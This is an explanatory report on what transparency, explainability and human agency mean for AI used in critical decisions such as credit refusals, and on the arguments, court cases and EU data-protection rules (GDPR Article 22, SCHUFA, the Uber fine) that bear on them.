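# Explainability and Human Agency as Requirements for AI Used in Critical Decisions

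## What transparency, explainability and human agency mean

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. These are critical decisions, meaning they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Many laws and policy frameworks require explainability and human agency for AI used in such decisions, in addition to the ordinary duty to disclose that an AI system is in use. Explainability means that someone can say, in terms a given audience understands, what led the system to its output. Human agency is people's ability to make informed choices about an AI system and to act on its decisions, including by refusing or challenging them.

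Chen (2024) describes a borrower called Alice in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, a report on a meeting of regulators, companies and academics in Singapore. Alice gives a bank all the information it needs, and the bank evaluates her application with an AI system and refuses it without giving reasons. She might want to know whether the bank used AI, how its system works in general, what led to this particular refusal, and who, if anyone, could have changed the result.

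The bank can answer any one of these questions and leave the others open. If the application form mentions automated scoring, Alice learns only that AI played a part. If she reads a brochure on how the bank trains and tests its system, she learns what kinds of factors it considers, but not which of them counted against her. The question of who could have changed the result is more about power than information, because she could have a full and correct account of her refusal and still find nobody at the bank with the authority to reverse it.

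Transparency means making information about an AI system and its use available to those who need it. This includes notice that AI was involved and, on most accounts, a general description of the system. Explainability concerns what led to a particular decision, such as a refusal. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, without a separate method to explain them. A short list of factors with fixed weights is interpretable, but a large neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of numerical weights set during training, usually is not.

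Authors disagree about what "transparency", "explainability" and "human agency" mean. A duty of "transparency" may or may not require a reason for Alice's refusal, depending on whose definition applies.

### How the main frameworks define the words

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), ties each term to a question. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC complain of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in their joint technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), then offer their own definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, treats transparency and explainability together in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. PANELFIT, an EU research project on the ethics and law of information technology,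 restates the 2019 account by the European Commission's expert group on AI.

| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it ("what happened") | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation ("how") | The meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose ("why") |
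| ISO/IEC | Appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | A given human audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | "Intrinsic" interpretability: the model holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form |
| OECD | Disclosure that AI is in use, and an understanding of how developers build, train and run it | People affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it | Not a separate term |
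| EU expert group, as restated by PANELFIT | Traceability, explainability and communication together | People can understand and trace the system's decisions, and the organisation can explain its own related choices | Not a separate term |

The definitions conflict most plainly over which term covers "why" a system made its decision. NIST uses interpretability for "why" and explainability for "how". ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted an earlier ISO definition in which explainability covers "why", and Chen uses the term in the same way.

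*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), an earlier NIST paper, makes a matching division. It draws on experimental psychology to argue that explanation and interpretation are distinct mental processes. In its example, a car's "check engine" light is on. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. For Alice, the explanation would be an account of how her debts and payment history combined into a score, and the interpretation would be that the bank considers her too likely to default. She needs something from each, because the interpretation alone gives her nothing to check and she may not understand the full explanation.

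Even NIST has not applied this division consistently. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report published five months later with Broniatowski among its authors, requires explanations that the intended recipient can understand. Explanation therefore includes much of what Broniatowski had reserved for interpretation.

Computer scientists often use "interpretability" in another sense. Broniatowski quotes Cynthia Rudin's definition of an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people already know about the domain. Designers might, for instance, require a credit model's estimated risk to rise with debt. An explainable model, in Rudin's usage, is a black box with a second model built afterwards to explain it. ISO/IEC's "intrinsic interpretability" is close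 to Rudin's sense of interpretability, and both differ greatly from NIST's. A supplier could meet a demand for interpretability in NIST's sense by attaching a plain-language statement to a neural network's output, but a demand in Rudin's sense would probably rule that network out.

The EU expert group made explainability one of three elements of transparency, along with traceability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, the labelling and the algorithms well enough for someone to find out later why a decision went wrong. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do. The group defined explainability unusually broadly, to include how far the system shapes the organisation's decisions and why the organisation uses it. Alice could therefore ask the bank to justify using the system, as well as the decision about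 her.

ISO/IEC, by contrast, keep transparency out of their concept of explainability, and NIST treats the two as distinct characteristics that support each other. The OECD's principle places information about the factors and logic behind a decision under a commitment to "transparency and responsible disclosure", but the accompanying rationale defines explainability separately. Alice's question about how the system works in general could fall under either concept. The OECD counts the answer as transparency, while ISO/IEC would call it a global explanation, which covers how the model arrives at its predictions overall, rather than a local explanation, which covers a single prediction.

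Smaller differences in wording can matter as much. The general ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI defines transparency as information "made available" to stakeholders. TS 6254 replaces those words with "communicated", and in the final draft of a companion standard, 12792, stakeholders "receive" the information (ISO/IEC, 2025). If the bank describes its system in a public register that Alice has never heard of, it has made the information available but has not communicated it to her.

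The TS 6254 definition of an explanation also has a gap, because it allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification only has to be sufficient for reaching that decision, whether or not it was the actual cause. Suppose the system refused Alice because of a missed payment, and the bank writes that her income was too low, which would also have been enough for a refusal. The letter counts as an explanation under TS 6254 because it gives a justification, even though it misstates why she was refused. Phillips and colleagues close the gap with a separate principle, explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. They add that an explanation's accuracy does not depend on whether the decision itself was right.

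NIST's 2023 definitions of transparency, explainability and interpretability still stand, but they may change. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions affects the definitions. NIST had not published the revision as of early December 2026. Its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), titled with the name that US agencies now use for the technology, still listed the existing framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

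It is better for a policy or purchase contract to state what information is required, about which decision and for whom, than to rely on a label such as "transparency" or "explainability". ISO and IEC take a similar view, and offer TS 6254 as help with regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another".

### Open systems without explanations, and secret ones with them

People use "black box" for two different conditions, either of which can occur without the other. ISO/IEC call a system a closed box if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if it lacks intrinsic interpretability.

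Suppose Alice's bank publishes its whole credit model, a neural network, including the weights (the numbers that training produced), the code and a careful description of the data. Hardly anything about the system is secret. But the weights are millions of numbers, and ISO/IEC note that a structure of that size does not usually represent a decision process in an intelligible way. Alice can run her application through the model and get the same refusal, which confirms the result without giving her a reason. Access to the model does help a specialist who wants to explain the decision, but the specialist still has to build that explanation with a separate method.

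An organisation can have an explainable system without explaining its decisions. Imagine a different bank, which scores applicants with a points table. It gives 40 points for two years in the same job, 35 for an income above a set level and 30 for a year without a missed payment, and it refuses anyone below 90. Alice has the job and the income but missed one payment, so she scores 75. With a clean year she would have scored 105 and got the loan. Any clerk with the table could explain the refusal in a sentence, but the bank keeps the table private and sends her a form letter. Alice knows no more about why she was refused than she would if a neural network had made the decision.

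Full disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for explanation, and few frameworks ask for it. The OECD holds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. Chen draws a comparison with aspirin, which doctors prescribed correctly long before they fully understood how it works, and says that patients need the dosage and the precautions. The comparison suits general explanations of how a system works, but it is weaker for a refusal, since Alice wants to know what happened in her own case and a leaflet for all borrowers cannot cover that.

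Transparency is still useful beyond the individual case. NIST points out that outsiders can hardly establish whether an opaque system is accurate or fair, although transparency does not guarantee that it is either. If a flaw in the training data caused Alice's refusal, the same flaw may affect other applicants, and none of them can tell from their own letter.

### Human agency and human oversight

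In Alice's story, human agency can belong to both Alice and the loan officer who sees the system's score. Alice has it if she can decline to be assessed by a machine, ask for a person to review the refusal, or dispute the refusal with some chance of success. The officer has it if she understands the score well enough to judge how much weight to give it and is free to set it aside. ISO/IEC give the example of a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it looks atypical. The EU expert group made human agency a separate requirement from transparency, but the two overlap because its transparency requirement also asks, under "communication", for the option of dealing with a human where fundamental rights require it.

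Human oversight is narrower and means that assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. An overseer at the bank might watch refusal rates, send unusual cases for review, or switch the system off. One reason for oversight, according to NIST, is that managing risk may require human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. The overseer works for the bank, and Alice may never know the overseer exists, so oversight can work well while she has no agency. The bank could also offer her an appeal but assign nobody to notice that the system has been wrongly refusing people for months.

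### Provider, deployer and affected person

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on both requirements, assigns duties by role. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The affected person is the person the deployer makes a decision about. If a bank uses a software company's system to score Alice's credit, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and Alice is the affected person. A bank that builds its own system for its own loans is both provider and deployer.

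These terms avoid confusion over the word "user". For Chen, users are the individuals who deal with a deployer's AI product, including Alice. ISO/IEC list judges and doctors as AI users and have a separate category of "AI subject", but elsewhere they also describe a loan applicant as an end user. A rule that systems must be explainable "to users" could therefore protect either Alice or the loan officer. The officer needs to know when the score is unreliable, while Alice needs to know what counted against her and what she can do about it.

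Information has to pass along this chain. According to Chen's report, developers (the Act calls them "providers") should give deployers detailed information on data, model structure, risks and limitations. Deployers should then give the people they serve a shorter account in plain language, and both should give regulators enough information to check compliance. If the bank's software supplier never documented which factors its model uses, the bank has no accurate information to give Alice.

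### Duties that grow with the consequences

No framework discussed here requires all of this of every system. Phillips and colleagues say that some AI systems may not require explanations, and their examples of outputs show why. They include a corrected sentence, an approved or denied loan, and a list of recommended films, which hardly anyone needs explained.

Duties are usually graded, with light disclosure for many systems and heavier duties for critical decisions. The OECD wants disclosure in proportion to the importance of the interaction. Chen's report allows minimal transparency for systems with negligible risk but calls for strict controls on those that significantly affect human rights or safety. The EU expert group tied the right to demand an explanation to systems with a significant impact on people's lives, and NIST advises developers and deployers to consider adjusting their practices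 when life and liberty are at stake. The AI Act makes graded duties law. The provider of a customer-service chatbot mainly has to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, which generally include those that score people's creditworthiness. For these systems, the Act adds duties of documentation and human oversight and, in many cases, a right to an explanation.

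The grade depends on the effect on people and has little to do with how sophisticated the technology is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes this point in a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could tighten as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase, with more direct human oversight for the more serious uses. A simple rules-based program with authority to start payments, for example, could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The wording is permissive throughout ("could", "may"), and the framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and at agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves. A conventional scoring model like the one that refused Alice falls under the OCC's separate principles on model risk. The same reasoning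 still applies, and it implies that the secret points table deserves as much scrutiny as the neural network, because either can lead to her being refused the loan.

The case for grading rests partly on cost and accuracy. The OECD warns that an explainability requirement can add costs that fall hardest on small firms, and can make a system less accurate if developers have to reduce the problem to the few variables a person can follow. Chen concludes that if the most accurate models are the hardest to explain, strict explainability rules would keep them out of the high-risk uses where accuracy matters most. That conclusion depends on a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Chen presents the trade-off as well documented, but NIST says only that organisations "might" face it, so each bank has to find out whether it exists for its own model and data.

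## Why people are owed explanations of critical decisions

If explaining its refusals costs a bank money or makes its decisions less accurate, it matters what the explanations are for. People give at least six reasons for demanding them, and each requires a different kind of explanation. For example, a letter that helps Alice plan her next application may be useless for showing that the bank made a mistake.

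### Six reasons, and the explanation each calls for

The simplest reason is that explanations help people find errors. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show that Alice missed a payment. She can catch the error without seeing the scoring formula if the bank tells her which facts counted against her. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls this an outcome-based explanation, and US credit law has long required lenders to give one.

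Alice would struggle to find errors in the model itself. Selbst and Barocas describe a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted complications from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This matched the records, but only because asthma patients came to hospital early and doctors treated them urgently. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have turned away some of the people in most danger. People who knew the medicine had to examine how the model treated asthma across all patients to find the flaw.

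Discrimination rarely shows in a single refusal letter, even a plausible one. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, points out that US employment law therefore uses statistical patterns to detect it. Regulators become suspicious if an employer hires from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, and the employer must then justify its procedure. This supports the view that people are owed an explanation of the whole procedure once someone has found a pattern.

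If Alice accepts the refusal and wants a loan next year, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in her circumstances would have changed the decision. This gives her recourse, meaning steps she can take towards a different result. Selbst and Barocas see real value in such explanations but object that this approach takes the bank's rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people refused.

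To contest the decision, or challenge it as wrong, Alice also has to know the rule and why the bank thinks it applies to her. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. The figure may be correct, but it doesn't provide a legal justification for counting age at all. Górski argues that the EU's right to an explanation of credit decisions should include that justification.

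Accountability concerns the public as well as Alice. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power over people must be widely knowable and open to challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. He calls for an explanation of who chose the system, for what purpose and on what evidence.

The last reason to explain a decision is respect for the person it affects. In Kafka's *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge, and most readers find the silence horrifying in itself. Selbst and Barocas cite research by Tom Tyler and others showing that people can find a proceeding fair and tolerable even when they lose, if they are treated properly. They add that respect is hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness and gives little guidance on what kind of explanation to provide. People might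 also feel well treated if they received a courteous letter that explained nothing.

### Rules that people can read but cannot defend

Selbst and Barocas argue that most demands for explanation address only the problem of inscrutable models, whose rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. A model may also be nonintuitive, which means that people can read its rules but cannot say why they work. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on this finding would be easy to follow, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know why their choice of browser mattered.

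Disclosure laws and technical methods mostly address inscrutability. They describe a model's rules, and people then use intuition to judge whether those rules are any good. Intuition worked for the pneumonia model because doctors know what asthma does. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer, even an expert might have been unable to explain the link and had no good grounds for dismissing it.

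People also find plausible explanations too easily. In another example, researchers discovered that a model told wolves from huskies largely by the snow in the background of the photographs. The mistake seems easy to understand, since wolves live in snowy places. But Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and that the explanation would have sounded just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

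Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so intuition will fail as a way to judge a model's rules in many of the cases where the model is most useful. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people also need to know why the model has those rules. This requires records of the developers' choices, including what they meant the model to predict, which data they collected and which alternatives they rejected.

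Their example is a lender whose model uses social media data and disproportionately refuses Black applicants. If a lawyer asks the engineer in court what social media has to do with credit, she can only answer that the data predict default. Her team's records might show that they also tested the model without those data and found a wider racial gap. That would be a reason for using the data, and nobody could have discovered it by inspecting the model.

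This proposal relies on the firm under suspicion to keep honest records, and those records may stay private until a lawsuit or an audit reveals them. It would help regulators and litigants much more than it would help Alice.

### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh starts with the person affected by a decision and treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. On this view, anyone defending a right must show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable.

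People are owed explanations of critical decisions because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests when an institution makes its rules, plan their conduct around those rules, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. This interest matters most when an institution has power over people and they cannot realistically avoid it. Someone who cannot learn the rules of such an institution is in the position of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whether the obstacle is an algorithm or a traditional bureaucracy.

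Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013. Each employer used a personality test, and each rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a red score means little to them unless the employer also has to explain why the score should matter.

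People therefore have a right to know the decision rule and the main reasons for it, so that they can challenge a decision or comment on a proposed rule. They also have a right to reliable information about what causes the outcomes the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, because they need both this information and the rule to plan.

The argument is most open to objection on cost. An accurate explanation tailored to each person may be too expensive, and a simple account of a complex model may be false. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level account of the rules, plus free expert advisers to help people use it, much as caseworkers do for welfare claimants. If even that account would be too inaccurate to use, institutions may not rely on the system to impose serious harms or withhold entitlements, but they have more leeway when they distribute benefits such as jobs.

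In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, including an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision. They accept that explanations are sometimes useful, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Decisions that follow no settled rule are also difficult to explain. An employer may work out what makes a good candidate only while reading the applications, and any neat rule it reports afterwards may misdescribe how it chose. Vredenburgh's proposal therefore fits lenders and benefits offices better than recruitment.

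### Reasons as a condition of choosing

Some philosophers argue that people are owed explanations because they have deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and carry out plans for reasons of their own. These philosophers think the same duty applies to human decisions as to automated ones. Every automated decision depends on people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to use the system. If a doctor phones a patient and tells her she needs heart surgery without giving a reason, the patient is as unable to decide what to do as if a machine had told her the same thing.

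A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know why her doctor recommends it. If the doctor relied on scanning software, the patient also needs to know why the doctor trusts it. A technical history of how the software reached its result would not help her.

Nobody has a right to every fact that would improve a decision. On this argument, people are owed information only if it bears on beliefs or goals central to their lives and some person or institution is responsible for providing it. When both conditions hold, withholding reasons resembles lying, which prevents people from properly choosing. A lender whose borrower never intends to repay has agreed to a loan, but is really giving the money away, which the lender never agreed to do. A patient who asks for reasons and gets none, or gets pages of statistics she cannot use, cannot properly choose either.

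The comparison works best when the person still has a choice to make, as patients do. Alice has less left to decide, but the bank's reasons still affect whether she reapplies, complains or gives up.

### Human deciders are opaque too

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the objection that it is unfair to expect more of a model than of a loan officer. The objection may seem right if it makes no moral difference whether a person or a machine decides. Its premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

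Loan officers may rely heavily on a first impression, and people often invent plausible reasons for their decisions afterwards without realising it. Yet a human decider need only offer a few sentences of ordinary reasons. Some critics therefore oppose rules that require disclosure of a model's inner workings, and some of them still support a right to explanation.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that algorithms should meet the higher standard in two kinds of situation. Another reply is that if human deciders are opaque, institutions should raise the standard for them rather than lower it for machines. Scale also matters. An officer prejudiced against Alice's neighbourhood harms the applicants at one desk, and a colleague may not share the prejudice, whereas a bank applies a faulty model to everyone. The bank can also rerun a model as often as it likes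 with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an officer.

The objection is still right about the level of detail. Alice needs reasons that she can use, not the model's weights.

### Proven accuracy without an explanation

A harder objection comes from medicine, where doctors have prescribed aspirin and other drugs without knowing how they work. Lithium has been used for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it stabilises mood. Good explanations have also led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should first ask for proof that a system works, and choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it may be a "lethal prejudice".

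*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to that charge by arguing that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. This gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

The comparison with medicines also assumes that someone has proved the system's accuracy. A drug trial compares people who took the drug with people who did not, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Developers can also prove that a system accurately predicts the wrong thing. The pneumonia model predicted how patients fared under the care they were already getting, which is a poor guide to who needs care. And if a system is right about 95 people in 100, the other five still need a way to show that it is wrong about them.

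In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) dismiss explainable AI as "fool's gold" for legislators who want transparency. They see more promise in models that people can interpret directly, but warn that these may be less accurate, and would prefer to make that tradeoff openly.

### Gaming, trade secrets and distraction

*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists other drawbacks of full transparency, including lost privacy if datasets become public, lost competitive advantage and "gaming the system". People game a system when they change what it measures about them without changing what it is supposed to predict. Selbst and Barocas note that nobody can game a factor they cannot change, and that an applicant who alters her behaviour to raise her score may really have become a better risk.

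The danger of gaming is greater if the system relies on a proxy. Vredenburgh imagines a ranking that uses recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, so a university can climb by building them without making students better off. The suggested remedy is to tell people what causes the desired outcome, not which proxies the system uses. That reduces gaming but leaves people knowing less about how the system evaluated them.

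Trade secrecy better justifies withholding a formula than withholding the reasons for a decision. A bank can tell a person which facts affected its decision without publishing its model, and it can show its records to a regulator in confidence. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities and courts, not the company, must weigh trade secrets against a person's rights.

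Smith (2025) worries in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that explanations reveal too little of what matters. A claimant may learn why an algorithm denied her benefits without learning where its data came from, what commercial interests shaped it, or whether the agency should have automated the decision. Responsibility may also be spread across so many agencies and contractors that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Ji (2026) similarly argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that recourse usually starts after someone else has set the goal. Some people never ask for an explanation at all. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

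Smith does not want to abandon transparency, and the objection is mainly to treating individual explanations as a sufficient safeguard. Selbst and Barocas discuss a public impact statement that would require developers to consider alternatives, including not building the system. If developers publish a draft and invite comments, people can argue about whether the system should exist before anyone depends on it.

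### Houston, Michigan and Wisconsin

Vredenburgh gives the example of Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex proprietary model to identify weak teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In Houston, teachers took a similar complaint to court. Their district rated them partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results compared with a statistical prediction. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret, and the district treated low scores as grounds for dismissal.

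The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017 a federal court rejected their argument that the scores were too poor a measure to be lawful. It let their claim of unfair procedure go forward, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. In the settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

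To check their scores, teachers in Houston needed the data and enough of the method to repeat the calculation. A better-worded explanation would have changed little, because a teacher who hears that her pupils improved less than predicted cannot test the claim. Even with the data and method, correcting her score could have changed other teachers' scores, because the model calculated them together. An explanation of the scores also could not have settled whether test results are a fair measure of teaching.

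A plain explanation could have done much more in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, and for almost two years it issued many fraud findings with no human involvement. One source of error was how the system calculated weekly earnings. When an employer reported a worker's pay for a three-month period, the system could spread it evenly over all the weeks. Someone who had worked for only part of that period and then honestly claimed benefits would seem to have hidden her earnings.

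Michigan's unemployment agency sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a lack of response as grounds for finding fraud. It imposed penalties of up to four times the disputed sum and took money from wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and found that 93% were wrong. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million.

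Vredenburgh describes a very similar mistake in Australia, where the government averaged people's yearly income over fortnights to look for welfare overpayments. Public campaigns publicized the method, and people with irregular work could then correct false debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. An equally simple explanation of the method used in Michigan would have let many workers disprove the charge with a few payslips. But it would not have helped those who never saw the notice. They needed someone at the agency to check the finding before the agency took their money.

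In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge had a report in which COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated Loomis as high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the tool, but he argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the result because the tool's maker kept the weighting of the factors secret.

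Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. It also required the scores to come with written warnings that, among other things, the method is proprietary, the scores rest on data about groups, and some studies suggest the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

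With the weights, Loomis's lawyers could have checked the calculation and seen how COMPAS took account of his sex, another of his complaints. The warnings didn't let them do either, and they gave judges a reason for caution but no indication of how far a particular score might be wrong. A full explanation would probably not have shortened his sentence, though, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. It also could not have shown that the tool belonged in a sentencing hearing. According to Selbst and Barocas, the tool's original purpose was to identify people who would need more help from social services after release.

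## Deciding whether a decision is covered

Alice's bank may have no legal duty to explain its refusal, even if it has good reasons to do so. If the bank is in the EU, its compliance officer has to check two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions that organisations make about people by computer, whether or not the software counts as AI. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the use their providers intend. The same refusal can fall under both laws, one of them or neither. It makes sense to start with the GDPR because it has applied since 2018, whereas the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

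### The three conditions in Article 22

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The compliance officer therefore has to check whether there is a decision, whether it is solely automated and whether its effects are serious enough. Article 22 applies only if all three conditions are met.

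Automated processing includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or economic situation. Profiling alone does not trigger Article 22. A shop that guesses its customers' tastes is profiling them, but it usually makes no decision that seriously affects them.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law provides. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The refusal Alice received clearly meets this condition.

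It is harder to say when a decision is "solely" automated. In joint guidelines in 2018, EU data protection authorities interpreted the term to cover any decision that an organisation reaches without meaningful human involvement. In their view, involvement is meaningful only if someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data. On this reading, a bank could not escape Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm". Records of how often loan officers depart from the score would help the bank show that their involvement is meaningful, although a low rate might only mean that the score is usually right.

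A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let Alice obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data.

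### When a score is itself the decision

One company often calculates a score and another acts on it, so it may be unclear which of them made the decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

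The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could count as an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. A narrower reading would also have left a gap in protection. The credit agency, SCHUFA, knew how it had produced the score but would have had no duty under Article 22 to tell the applicant, OQ, while the bank might have had that duty but generally lacked the information.

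The same reasoning could apply to companies that screen tenants or job applicants for clients. If the score determines the outcome in nearly every case, having a client's employee sign the refusal does not exempt the screening company. The company therefore needs to find out how its clients use its scores.

The CJEU did not set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. An agency is covered if its clients reject almost everyone with a low score, and probably not covered if they treat the score as a minor factor, but many agencies will fall between these cases. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores, because the court relied on there being three parties. This may not matter much in practice, since a bank that almost always follows its own score would struggle to show meaningful human involvement.

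The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the bank can break it even if Alice never invokes it. The bank has to establish that an exception applies before it lets the system decide.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for breaking this prohibition and for telling drivers too little about automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

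Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they flagged for fraud. As Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the grounds included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers with low customer ratings also lost access temporarily and, the Dutch regulator found, sometimes permanently.

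*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the ruling to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money from rides. Even a temporary suspension can therefore meet the condition on effects.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The company told Sterling that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

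If Uber can show that people made the permanent deactivation decisions, those decisions would fall outside Article 22. Its other points look weaker as a defence. A chance to complain afterwards does not mean a person was involved in the original decision, and the GDPR already requires one for many of the automated decisions it permits. The number of drivers matters more for the size of the fine than for whether Uber broke the law.

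The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about suspensions like these. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a wider package on data law. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

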